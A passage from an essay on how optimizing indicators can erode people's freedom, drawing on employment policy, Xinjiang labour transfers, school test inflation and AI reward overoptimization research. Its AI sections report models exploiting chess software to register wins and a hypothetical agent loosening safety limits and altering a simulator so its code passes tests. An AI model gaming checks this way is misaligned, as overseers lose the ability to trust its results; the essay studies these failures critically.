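In January 2026 experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council went further, saying that workers reportedly had "no choice to refuse or change the work" because they feared punishment and arbitrary detention, and that in many cases the coercion might amount to a crime against humanity. Such experts work independently and do not speak for the UN, according to the news report *UN experts alarmed by China forced labour allegations*.

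China rejects all of this. The ILO committee quoted the Chinese government as calling the forced-labour issue "nothing but a downright lie". Chen said that people who leave Xinjiang for work register and go voluntarily, to give their families a better life and improve their skills. In October 2026, after the United States listed several more Chinese companies over forced labour, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the allegation the "lie of the century", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop interfering in internal affairs* (2026).

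Chen also said that rural incomes in Xinjiang had grown by 8.1% a year. If that is right, it is a real benefit, because money widens people's options even when they did not choose the job that pays it. Independent investigators have not had free access to the region, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say how many of the workers would have gone without pressure. The planning documents are stronger evidence than most because Chinese officials wrote them. They show that penalties for reluctance existed, but not how often anyone applied them.

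It is also unclear how much of the coercion came from the targets. The UN experts describe the transfers as part of a policy to re-engineer minorities' cultural identities, and the Chinese government links its poverty programmes to its campaign against religious extremism. A government with those aims might have coerced people without any quota. But a quota gives township officials a reason to treat each refusal as a shortfall, even if they have no interest in anyone's religion.

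### Changing what people want

An optimizer can raise attainment without forcing anyone if people stop wanting to refuse. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances. The political theorist Jon Elster based his model on the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen describes harsher cases, in which landless labourers and overworked domestic servants come to terms with their lot.

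Something similar might happen if Programme B ran for a generation. People who could not afford to stop working might come to despise anyone who did, and if the allowance then returned, few would claim it. Employment would stay near 97% without compulsion, and the gap between U and V would remain without anyone feeling it. People's capability sets would technically be as wide as at the start, because a person can be free to do something she doesn't want to do.

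V can also fall. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns notes that people with adaptive preferences may wrongly believe that an option is closed to them or that they should not take it. Options that few people use also tend to disappear, since an employer who never gets a request for part-time hours has little reason to keep offering them.

The goal itself depends partly on what people value. Sen recommends that a group choose for itself which capabilities matter, but Robeyns points out that a group with low aspirations may leave out some that it has learned to think unattainable. An optimizer that changed what people want could therefore change how a society defines V, and auditors who compared U with the new V might find nothing wrong.

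Some changes of mind are clearly welcome, such as when a campaign persuades girls that engineering is open to them. This raises an education statistic and probably their freedom too. The philosopher Serene Khader offers a way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. She defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we think she would not have formed it in good ones. This definition fits Sen's servant well, but it fits the population after a generation of Programme B less well, because people who want nothing but paid work may be flourishing at a basic level. Elster's account would class their preferences as adaptive, because it refers only to how a want arose.

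Some evidence shows that people's wants adapt to their circumstances, but it is patchy. Tania Burchardt, a social policy researcher, found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education did so, using a survey that has followed people born in Britain in 1970. Adaptation lowered attainment in this case, so a ministry trying to raise school completion would have good reason to reverse it. The development scholar David Clark found only limited support for the wider claim that poor people adapt to their poverty, and Khader warns that outsiders easily mistake a lack of options, or a sensible trade-off, for a distorted want. None of this work examined whether anyone had reshaped preferences to raise an indicator.

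AI systems could change what people think their options are with less effort than a propaganda campaign would take. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) argue that AI tools shape what people think they can achieve by making some possibilities visible and obscuring others. An automated careers adviser trained to maximize job placements might learn not to mention further study. Its users would remain free to study, but some would never consider it. Ratti and Graves's argument is conceptual, and they do not measure the size of such effects.

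### When achievement itself is the right aim

The argument is weak for functionings that almost nobody declines, such as being free from malaria or safe from assault. If a district has protected 97% of its people, the other 3% probably still need protection. The argument is much stronger for paid work, higher education and medical treatment, which many people have good reasons to turn down.

It also assumes that the option to decline is worth having, and for children it may not be. Nussbaum usually insists that governments should aim at capabilities and let individuals decide whether to use them, but in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) she holds that a state may require certain functionings of children, as with compulsory schooling, because adults' capabilities depend on them. According to Robeyns, capability theorists agree that functioning is the right concern for infants and for people with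 severe cognitive disabilities, who cannot make such choices.

Full attendance at primary schools is therefore no cause for alarm, as long as V includes pupils' freedom as adults and compulsory schooling delivers that freedom. Ratti and Graves note that a hypothetical law keeping everyone in school until 18 may fail to widen capabilities where local norms discourage educating girls or where schools are hard to reach. A government that fined absent pupils' families could raise attendance without changing those norms or what girls could do after leaving school.

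Some functionings, such as mental health and a basic education, protect the ability to choose, which can justify promoting them among adults too. Others protect people besides the person who achieves them. A child's protection from measles depends partly on whether other families vaccinate, and about 95% of people need to be immune to stop the disease from spreading. Raising coverage from 90% to 95% gives more freedom to babies too young for the vaccine and to people whose immune systems are too weak for it. Raising it from 98% to 100% does much less for them and overrides the last refusals. Protecting these people can justify pressure up to some level of coverage, but someone maximizing the vaccination rate would keep applying pressure until it reached 100%.

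Robeyns also argues that a generous welfare state may legitimately induce, and perhaps even force, its residents to acquire functionings such as literacy or the main local language. The state would have to distinguish people who could learn the language but don't from people who can't, which is often very hard. A supporter of Programme B might make a similar argument about work, that people who live on their neighbours' taxes owe something in return. Fairness may be a good reason to attach conditions to the allowance, but it doesn't make the people who have to meet them any freer. The employment rate would also rise by just as much if officials cut off carers and people too ill to hold a job for long.

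These exceptions cover many of the cases in which governments compel people, but not the case of a competent adult whose refusal does little harm to others, such as a woman who retires at 60 on her own savings. She lowers the employment rate just as much as someone who is desperate for a job and can't find one.

### Counting "choosing to work"

One possible fix is to include the choice in the indicator. Sen proposed the term *refined functioning* for an achievement described together with the alternatives the person had. For example, fasting differs from starving because a person who is fasting could eat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the economist Marc Fleurbaey has argued that a theory of justice should use refined functionings rather than capabilities alone, so that people's actual achievements still count.

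In the example, a refined employment rate would count only people who work and could have refused. It is 80 at the start, 84 under Programme A and 0 under Programme B, so B drops from first place to last. But the rate still gives no credit for the 16 people who decline work under A, so an optimizer would have an incentive to change what they want. Counting everyone who had a choice, whether or not they work, removes that incentive and gives 100 at the start, 100 under A and 3 under B. This version still ranks B last, but it scores A the same as the starting position even though A gave parents an option they had lacked, an improvement that only a metric counting options directly could capture.

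A statistician also has to find out who had a choice, usually from rules on paper, signatures or survey answers. An optimizer can produce all of these without giving anyone a choice. A ministry could keep the allowance in law but make it nearly impossible to claim, offer everyone two equally bad jobs, or collect signatures from people who are afraid to refuse. According to OHCHR, the UN experts who wrote about Xinjiang also described a programme that relocates whole Tibetan villages. Officials there reportedly "manufacture consent" with repeated home visits, hints of punishment, bans on criticism and threats to cut off essential services.

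The dispute over Xinjiang is about a refined functioning, which here means choosing to work when one could refuse. Both sides accept that millions of transfers took place. Chen claims that people register voluntarily, which implies that they chose to work, and the UN experts reply that refusing was too dangerous to be an option. A signed registration form would look the same whether or not the worker could safely refuse.

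The argument's first premise, that free people sometimes decline, suggests a partial check, because an absence of refusals would be evidence that people were not free. In Soviet elections, voters could strike out the only candidate's name, yet official turnout and support both regularly exceeded 99%, and few outsiders took this as proof that voters were content. However, an optimizer that expected auditors to look for refusals could arrange some. The later treatment of people who refuse is harder to fake, provided that someone independent can find them a year later and check that they have kept their income and liberty.

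## Does stronger optimization turn small errors into harm?

Many writers on AI safety think a flawed indicator does little damage until a powerful optimizer pursues it. *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay on AI alignment theory, describes flaws in a trained AI system that seem tolerable in conditions like those of its training and become really bad only under optimization pressure. It illustrates the danger with the old story of a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight.

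For indicators of freedom, the thesis is that a weak optimizer mostly exploits noise, while a strong one reaches states where a better indicator means less freedom. It has four premises:

1. A weak optimizer chooses among ordinary options, so its errors are mostly noise.
2. A stronger optimizer reaches rarer states.
3. In those states, the link between the indicator and people's freedom is weaker or reversed.
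4. Nothing else in the optimizer's aims holds it back.

If the link reverses, the conclusion follows. If it only weakens, a stronger optimizer wastes effort without making anyone less free.

### Harm from ordinary options

The thesis fits optimizers that only choose among existing options. A ministry that ranks training programmes will pick some that scored well by luck, but if the errors are normally distributed, it still finds better programmes when it has more to choose from. But governments also intervene in the world, and then even weak optimization can do harm. A warning letter pushed some unemployed people in Switzerland out of the labour force, and Turkish pupils who only wanted to finish their exercises learned less with a chatbot.

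*School ratings rise as graduation rates fall* (University of Texas at Austin, 2008) reports a similar problem in Texas, based on a study of 271,000 pupils in one of the state's large urban districts over seven years. Ratings went up while more pupils left without graduating. The dropout count omitted pupils who left because of pregnancy or prison, or who said they would take the GED, an exam for people without a high school diploma. A school could therefore lose many of its weakest pupils, whose scores pulled its rating down, without appearing to have a dropout problem.

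None of these optimizers was powerful, but their errors were systematic because they came from how people raised their scores. A weak optimizer's errors are mostly random only if it doesn't change the world.

### Which states a strong optimizer reaches

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer by how it changes the chances of different states of the world. With zero power, it leaves them alone. As its power k grows, the average of U never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to the states with the highest U. One optimizer that fits this definition multiplies the initial probability p(s) of each state s by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

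new probability of s ∝ p(s) × e^(k × U(s)).

In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction with two trains. The system agrees with people about three of the four possible states.

| State | Value to people (V) | Score (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

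Suppose that a crash has an initial probability of 1% and the other three states 33% each. The correlation between U and V is then 0.89, and the formula gives these results:

| Power (k) | Average U | Average V | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 82% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | over 99% |

A weak optimizer mostly shifts probability among the three ordinary states, which U ranks correctly, so V rises. A strong optimizer causes a crash almost every time. The crash is hard to predict from ordinary data, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99.

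The definition guarantees only that a strong optimizer reaches states with a high U, and these are not always rare. Where nearly every child already attends primary school, a government that maximizes attendance will reach a state almost the same as the current one. An employment rate of 65% leaves far more room for change. Power in this sense is also measured by results, however the optimizer achieves them, so a ministry with police and a benefits system may have more of it than a much cleverer planner who can only publish advice.

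### Language models that chased a score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on stronger optimization. Developers often train a language model with the help of a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how people would rate each answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested what happens when a language model is optimized too strongly for those predictions. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judgement (V) and trained smaller ones on its ratings to serve as the indicator (U). They then optimized versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in two ways. One was to generate up to 60,000 answers and keep the one with the highest U. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to make high-scoring answers more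 likely.

With both methods, V rose at first and then fell, while U went on rising. When they picked the best of n answers, V closely followed

V = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. V peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Picking from a list moves d very slowly, however. If V peaked at the best of 100 answers, the formula would bring it back to its starting level only at the best of about 5 million, far beyond anything in the experiment.

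Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors could not have produced this fall. They attribute it mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, even when the extra length no longer helps.

One of their results does not fit the thesis well. A language model with five times as many parameters reached its highest V at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between U and V. Better reward models clearly improved the results. Damage depended on how far the optimizer went and how good the indicator was, and hardly at all on how capable the optimizer was. But the researchers compared only two sizes of language model, and neither was powerful enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

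Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) later tested 30,400 combinations of simulated worlds, goals and indicators in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the worlds were small, such as a grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. V showed the same rise and fall in 19.3% of cases. In the rest, V at full optimization strength matched or exceeded its value at every weaker setting. They generated the goals and indicators at random, so the 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often a ministry's indicators would fail.

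They explain this geometrically. All the ways an agent could behave form a solid with flat faces, and U and V each increase in a fixed direction across it. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, an agent that starts inside and heads towards higher U also gains V. When the agent hits a face, it has to slide along that face, which can lower V. Each new face adds another chance of this, and the risk grows as the agent nears the maximum. In these simulations, V falls because the agent reaches the limits of what is possible, even though the formulas for U and V stay the same.

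These experiments used systems far weaker than today's. Developers still train on proxies because people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) warns that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy, but the result for the two sizes of GPT-3 does not fit that warning.

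### Indicators that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine when a reversal is certain. In their model, people care about several attributes, resources are limited, and U counts only some of the attributes. An optimizer can raise U by taking resources from any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum, so if it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

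They apply this to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but U measures only the first two. V is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 6 each, for a total of 16. As the optimizer raises revenue and engagement equally, V rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to about 14, when diversity and wellbeing reach zero.

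An employment rate leaves out the option to refuse work, so Programme B could raise it by taking that option from nearly everyone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that V eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. Loosely stated, the first is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and the second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

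Neth (2026) replies in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the model covers only one kind of indicator. Other indicators include everything that matters but weight it wrongly, or measure something that merely correlates with the goal. A composite index of health, schooling and income may well have the wrong weights, since nobody knows the right ones.

Neth also objects that the harm depends on the starting point and on how far the omitted attribute can fall. In his example, V is the sum of happiness and beauty, and U is happiness alone. The best possible total is about 6.6. Maximizing happiness drives beauty to zero and leaves a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each. The mathematical condition excludes any V with a lower limit, even though reversals can also happen with such a V.

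He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and matters so much that every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing U then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. If the omitted feature is the option to refuse work, the condition means that no rise in employment could make up for losing that option entirely. Sen and Nussbaum would probably agree, but a supporter of Programme B might not. The result also concerns only the long run and does not establish when the harm begins.

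An indicator that counts everything can also fail. Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a restaurant and has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings of the two, it would serve as many meals as possible and leave customers with no satisfaction, even though U rises with satisfaction.

The error in the weights need not be large. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward for reaching its final goal, but then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn another. If U also gives a twentieth of that reward each time the agent stays at the step just before the goal, the agent never moves on. Suppose a job centre earns 100 points for placing someone in a good job, which takes 50 weeks, and 5 points for each week it keeps someone on a course. Placements average 2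 points a week, so the centre scores more by keeping people on the course indefinitely.

### How typical are disastrous indicators?

Cross and colleagues prove that in a world with a finite number of states, none of them perfect, misjudging a single state can be enough for disaster. The junction with two switches has four states, but one with 20 switches has over a million, and a test of the AI system would have to rule out even a single misjudged state among them to exclude every disastrous indicator. In a world that varies continuously, no test that allows any error, however small, is strict enough, because some indicator will always pass it and still have a narrow spike of high U exactly where V is lowest.

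They say they have proved only that such indicators exist, not that training is likely to produce them. The spike is an unnatural shape, and they expect the most natural indicators that pass a strict test to serve people well.

As a rough illustration of the difference, suppose that the system at the junction misjudges one of the four states, chosen at random, and gives it a random score between 0 and 1. An optimizer that picks the highest U then causes a crash only if the misjudged state is the crash and its score exceeds 0.9, which has a 2.5% probability. Maximizing the flawed indicator is usually a good idea here, since the optimizer's choice has an average V of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a state picked at random.

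The result changes when there are more states. If the system misjudges one state in a thousand at a junction with 20 switches, about 1,000 states have random scores, and about 100 of those exceed 0.9. If the best state is worth 0.9, a strong optimizer will almost certainly pick a misjudged state, and its choice will be no better on average than a random one. All the gains disappear, but whether anyone is worse off than before depends on how a random state compares with the present one.

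In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that nearly all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing, while the present is worth much more. An agent that acts at random does little damage. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies still. But they worry that an agent that skilfully pursues an arbitrary indicator could make the world unrecognizable.

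In one example, an electricity company rewards an AI agent for reducing the number of outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. An incompetent agent could not do this, because it would struggle to get any code change accepted.

They also calculate how much information about V an indicator must contain to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent. The minimum is

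D / a,

where a is the highest chance that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D measures how far the required level of safety exceeds the result of pursuing an arbitrary indicator. Dividing by a makes the requirement enormous. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the indicator has to identify enough acceptable ones to include at least one that is. If the required level is 0.5, an arbitrary indicator yields 0.01 and a is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. The employment rates of several hundred districts would fit into a few kilobytes.

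This calculation assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. But people generalize, and anyone who knows that locked factory gates make workers unfree in one town knows the same about the next town. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes with the same value. They argue that the requirement would still be huge, but the extended version still assumes that knowing the value of one group doesn't help predict the value of another. Human values are probably much more regular than that.

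Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, gives the thesis its clearest support. For any limit on how much information an indicator can contain, some indicator within that limit leaves people better off than before, as long as the agent is suitably penalized for departing from default behaviour. Without the penalty, a very capable agent would cause a catastrophe by optimizing any indicator that contains too little information. The result assumes that some of the best default policies turn out better than others, and it does not show how to find the right indicator or how large the penalty should be.

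Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that a reversal is the plausible default for general-purpose AI. The error can grow in any of the many directions that an indicator leaves unconstrained, so they think its tail is unlikely to be thinner than the goal's. They add that nobody can predict where the reversal will begin, because that depends on a goal that nobody can write down.

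We should not assume that stronger optimization will eventually do harm just because the point at which it would is hard to locate. Not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no reason to think it is heavy, and employment and literacy rates have no heavy upper tail because they cannot exceed 100%. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant cites proofs that selecting ever more strongly on the indicator U can still improve the true goal even when the error has the heavier tail, for example if goal and error are independent and both have light tails.

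Writing U = V + X is harmless, since X is just the difference between U and V. Another participant dislikes the equation because it suggests that the indicator always contains the goal, obscured by noise. The mistake would be to assume that X is independent of V, since a single policy in Programme B raised X and lowered V.

### Two targets with real benefits

In 2004 the British government required English hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and later lowered the figure to 95%. Hospital managers could lose their jobs over poor results, according to the NBER paper *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. An obvious way to game the target was to admit patients just before the deadline, whether or not they needed a bed.

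Doctors did admit more patients and treat them more intensively. But in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) found that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department and that mortality fell by 14%. They estimated both effects from the unusual number of patients who left just before the four-hour mark. Mortality fell more in groups of patients whose waits fell more, but not in those whose admissions rose more. Shorter waits therefore seem to have saved lives, although the researchers warn in their VoxEU summary that this comparison does not prove causation.

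Other evidence suggests long waits are dangerous. Medical Xpress (2022) describes a study that found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. According to the IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the target cost about as much per year of healthy life as treatments the NHS normally funds.

Pressure might have helped here for at least two reasons. Doctors still wanted their patients to live, so they had a reason not to meet the target in ways that would kill people. Shorter waits also seem to be good for patients in themselves, so even staff who cared only about the target would have done some good. The study cannot separate these explanations. The target also gave hospitals no reward for seeing a patient in one hour instead of three, so they were not trying to make waits as short as possible.

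In Texas, one school rating system produced both benefit and harm. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed pupils who attended the state's high schools in the 1990s into adulthood. Schools at risk of a low rating raised their pupils' scores on high-stakes exams, and those pupils were later more likely to finish a four-year degree and earned more at 25. According to Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, weaker pupils at these schools also took more mathematics and were more likely to graduate on time. Pressure to reach a higher rating had no overall benefit, and the lowest-scoring pupils at schools under that pressure ended up with much less education and lower earnings.

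A school close to a low rating had many pupils who could pass with better teaching. A school aiming for a higher rating already had most of its pupils passing, so the rest were probably harder to help. It could also get weak pupils classified as needing special education, which exempted them from the test, and many schools seem to have done so. As with employment, the remaining gains were more likely to harm the people not yet counted in the figure.

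Neither study measured freedom, but survival, a degree and higher earnings all usually give people more options. The Texas study also doesn't show that stronger pressure did more harm, because nobody measured which group of schools was under more pressure. The groups differed in how their schools could most easily improve their ratings.

### Would a more capable AI respect the goal?

An AI system, like a person, can understand a goal without pursuing it. Current models can already explain why fasting differs from starving, and a system clever enough to reorganize a labour market would surely understand that its operators did not want forced labour, but it might impose forced labour anyway. The head of the transplant programme in New Jersey, for example, called his own plan unethical and still told his staff to carry it out.

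Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told AI models, including OpenAI's o3, to win against a strong chess program. The models often exploited flaws in the software to register a win after working out that they could not win by legal play, a conclusion that required them to distinguish legal from illegal play.

Whether a system acts on its understanding depends largely on its training. If developers reward an AI careers adviser for job placements, it will learn whatever produces placements, and understanding people better may only help it wear down their reluctance. If they reward it for doing what its users would want on reflection, the same understanding can keep it from doing so. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls for systems that learn the spirit of a task as well as its letter. Training for this is difficult because developers need to score it, and the score is another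 indicator that can fail as a target.

Greater capability could make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on what its developers reward. Even rare cheating could matter at scale, since a planner that cheated in 1% of 10,000 decisions would do so 100 times.

A system could also make people less free without cheating. If a ministry asked only for a higher employment rate, Programme B would deliver it without breaking any rule, so a model that never cheated might still recommend it.

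The theorems about maximizers may not apply to current models. Developers usually stop training a model and release it with its parameters fixed, so it may not be maximizing anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such a system is safe.

### A corrected thesis

Strong optimization is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. A more defensible thesis is that optimizing an indicator makes people less free under three conditions. First, the optimizer must be able to reach a state that has a higher U but leaves people with fewer options. Second, that state must be its best-scoring choice or the easiest way to improve its score. Third, neither its other aims nor anyone else must prevent it from going there.

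A stronger optimizer is more likely to do harm because it can reach more states, including some that nobody has observed, and because other people are less able to intervene. But even a weak optimizer can do harm if the easiest way to raise U is to take options away. A strong one can do good if people are free to refuse in the states with the highest U.

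## How to tell the three failures apart and limit each

Suppose a ministry runs a new training programme for a year and reports a record employment rate. The record may be due to luck, the programme may have raised the rate without giving anyone more options, or employment may have passed the point where more of it means more freedom. The rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but each predicts different results from further measurement.

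| Check | If the high score was luck | If the programme bypassed people's freedom | If employment is past a bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure U again a year later | U falls back | U stays high | U stays high |
| Compare V in districts with and without the programme, chosen at random | V rises by less than the first score suggested | V is no higher | V rises where U started low and falls where it started high |
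| Compare V across districts at rising levels of U | V rises steadily, but by less than U | V may still rise steadily, because other causes link the two | V levels off or falls |

### Measuring the winner again

The ministry can test for regressional failure by measuring the chosen programme again with an instrument whose errors are independent of the first one's. In the earlier example, the best of a thousand programmes had an expected score of 4.58 and an expected goal of 2.29. A second, unbiased measurement would average 2.29, because the error that helped the programme win doesn't affect it. The ministry should therefore use the first score to choose a programme and the second to report what the programme achieved.

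The second instrument can be much less precise than the first. If its errors have a standard deviation of 2, twice that of the first, one new measurement gives little information. But the average over 50 programmes chosen in the same way has a standard error of about 0.3, easily small enough to distinguish 2.29 from 4.58. This makes the test practical for real freedom, because an outside survey could ask former trainees which other jobs they could have taken. Imprecise answers would be good enough if their errors were unrelated to those in the employment records.

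The test misses any error that the two instruments share. If both rely on the training centre's files, an invented placement will appear in both. Even a surveyor who visits the workplace will confirm only that a trainee has a job, not whether the trainee took it because officials threatened to cut her benefits.

### Randomizing, and measuring by another route

To test for causal failure, the ministry needs to assign the programme to districts at random and then measure the goal in a way the programme did not target, such as an exam that nobody prepared for or earnings some years later. Random assignment is needed because the districts may otherwise differ for reasons unrelated to the programme, and the separate measure because a rise in the indicator would not show that the goal had improved. The Kenyan exam prizes were assigned at random, but they did not improve results on a separate measure.

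Random noise in the measure of freedom is again manageable. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.5 needs about twice as many respondents as a perfect one to detect the same effect. But a larger sample does not help if the programme changes how people answer. For example, someone who fears losing her benefits may tell an interviewer that she works by choice.

The choice of whom to survey also matters. If a trial of Programme B, which withdrew a public allowance, followed only the 17 people who took jobs, it would miss the 80 others who lost the option of leaving their jobs. Small trials can also mislead about large programmes, for example when pupils compete for a fixed number of secondary school places.

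### Looking for a bend

To detect extremal failure, the ministry can check whether the goal keeps rising at the same rate at successive levels of the indicator. This is difficult because few cases lie at the top. In the earlier example with a reversal at 2, only about 23 in a thousand were past the turning point. If the ministry measures V with an error whose standard deviation is 1, its estimate of the slope among those 23 cases will average −1, with a standard error of about 0.6. That is usually enough to show that V has stopped rising one for one with U, but often too imprecise to show that V is falling.

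Differences between places can also cause a bend, as poverty does among the countries with the highest employment rates. Assigning several target levels at random would avoid this problem. However, the ACCORD diabetes trial randomly assigned two levels and still could not separate the effect of the level from that of the drastic treatment needed to approach it.

A comparison can't show what happens above the highest level that anyone has tried. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, the types of failure tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. The order is only rough, since suits and tea sets were enough to produce a causal failure in Kenya. But it means that a policy can pass every test at ordinary strength and fail later, when optimization is stronger. Adversarial failure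 is especially hard to detect early, because someone who plans to manipulate an indicator has a reason to wait until the testing is over.

### Auditing test scores in Texas

School systems have more experience with such checks than most. In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate, and the results affected the evaluations of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that outside administrators give to a sample of pupils. Not much depends on a school's NAEP results, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for the test.

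Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.13 standard deviations in reading on NAEP and 0.31 on TAAS. Pupils of colour gained 0.15 on NAEP and up to 0.49 on TAAS. If the NAEP gain stands for ΔV, the error ΔX made up roughly 60–70% of the gain on TAAS. Reading scores on NAEP also rose by about as much in the country as a whole. In fourth-grade mathematics, however, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP, well above the national gain, so some of the improvement was probably real, although TAAS again showed much larger gains.

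The gap between white and black pupils shrank substantially on TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP. By 1998, the TAAS gap was about half the NAEP gap.

Gains this large across a whole state are unlikely to be luck and look more like a causal failure. Texas published the questions after each exam, and the next year's questions were very similar, so pupils could practise for them without getting much better at reading. Klein and colleagues consider this plausible but did not establish it. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article critical of research on score inflation, blames cheating by educators under lax security, and disputes that high stakes are the cause. Cheating would also be a causal failure, but the remedy would be better security. The two tests may also cover somewhat different skills. Since all Texas schools faced the same stakes, the rest of the country is only a rough substitute for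 a randomized control group.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after TAAS. Among individual pupils, TAAS mathematics scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on another mathematics test. Correlations normally rise when researchers compare school averages, because individual errors cancel out, but this one fell to 0.02. The three other tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88 across the same schools. We would expect a pattern like this if schools differed greatly in how much they coached pupils for TAAS. But the schools were not representative, and with only 20 of them the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5.

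Haney's *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* reports another warning sign. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of pupils passing all three TAAS graduation tests rose by 20%, while the share passing all parts of a college-readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. Some of that fall may reflect a change in who took the college-readiness test.

### When the audit is noisy too

More recent data suggest that state scores still rise too fast, but by less. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that from 2009 to 2024, state tests overstated progress on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. NAEP is itself imprecise. Its two-year trends have a reliability of only 0.49, and 0.38 since 2015, so at least half of the variation between states in those trends is noise. A gap between the two tests in a single state may therefore reflect error in NAEP. Reardon and colleagues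 combine both trends and shrink the result towards the average, which can give a better estimate than NAEP alone. Their method needs results on both tests from many states, and nobody has comparable data for real freedom.

Separate audit tests are often unavailable, and pupils may not try hard on a test that does not count. As Klein and colleagues point out, low effort would not distort a comparison of gains if it stayed constant, but it could change. Koretz and Béguin (2010) therefore proposed putting audit questions into the high-stakes test itself. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of this approach, on mathematics tests already known to have inflated scores. The audit questions often worked as expected.

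An audit also must have no consequences for the people it checks. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) describes how Britain's phonics check for young children, which helps find those at risk of reading difficulties, soon became a way to grade schools and teachers. If an official's career depended on a survey of people's options, she would have the same reason to influence the answers as she now has to influence the employment rate.

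### Shrinking scores and adding indicators

Shrinking noisy scores towards the average is the obvious remedy for regressional failure, but it doesn't reveal causal failure. A centre that inflates its placement figures by the same amount every year has very stable scores, so a statistician who estimates reliability from that stability will treat the inflation as merit. Shrinkage also can't correct a reversal in the relationship between indicator and goal at extreme scores, because noise doesn't cause the reversal.

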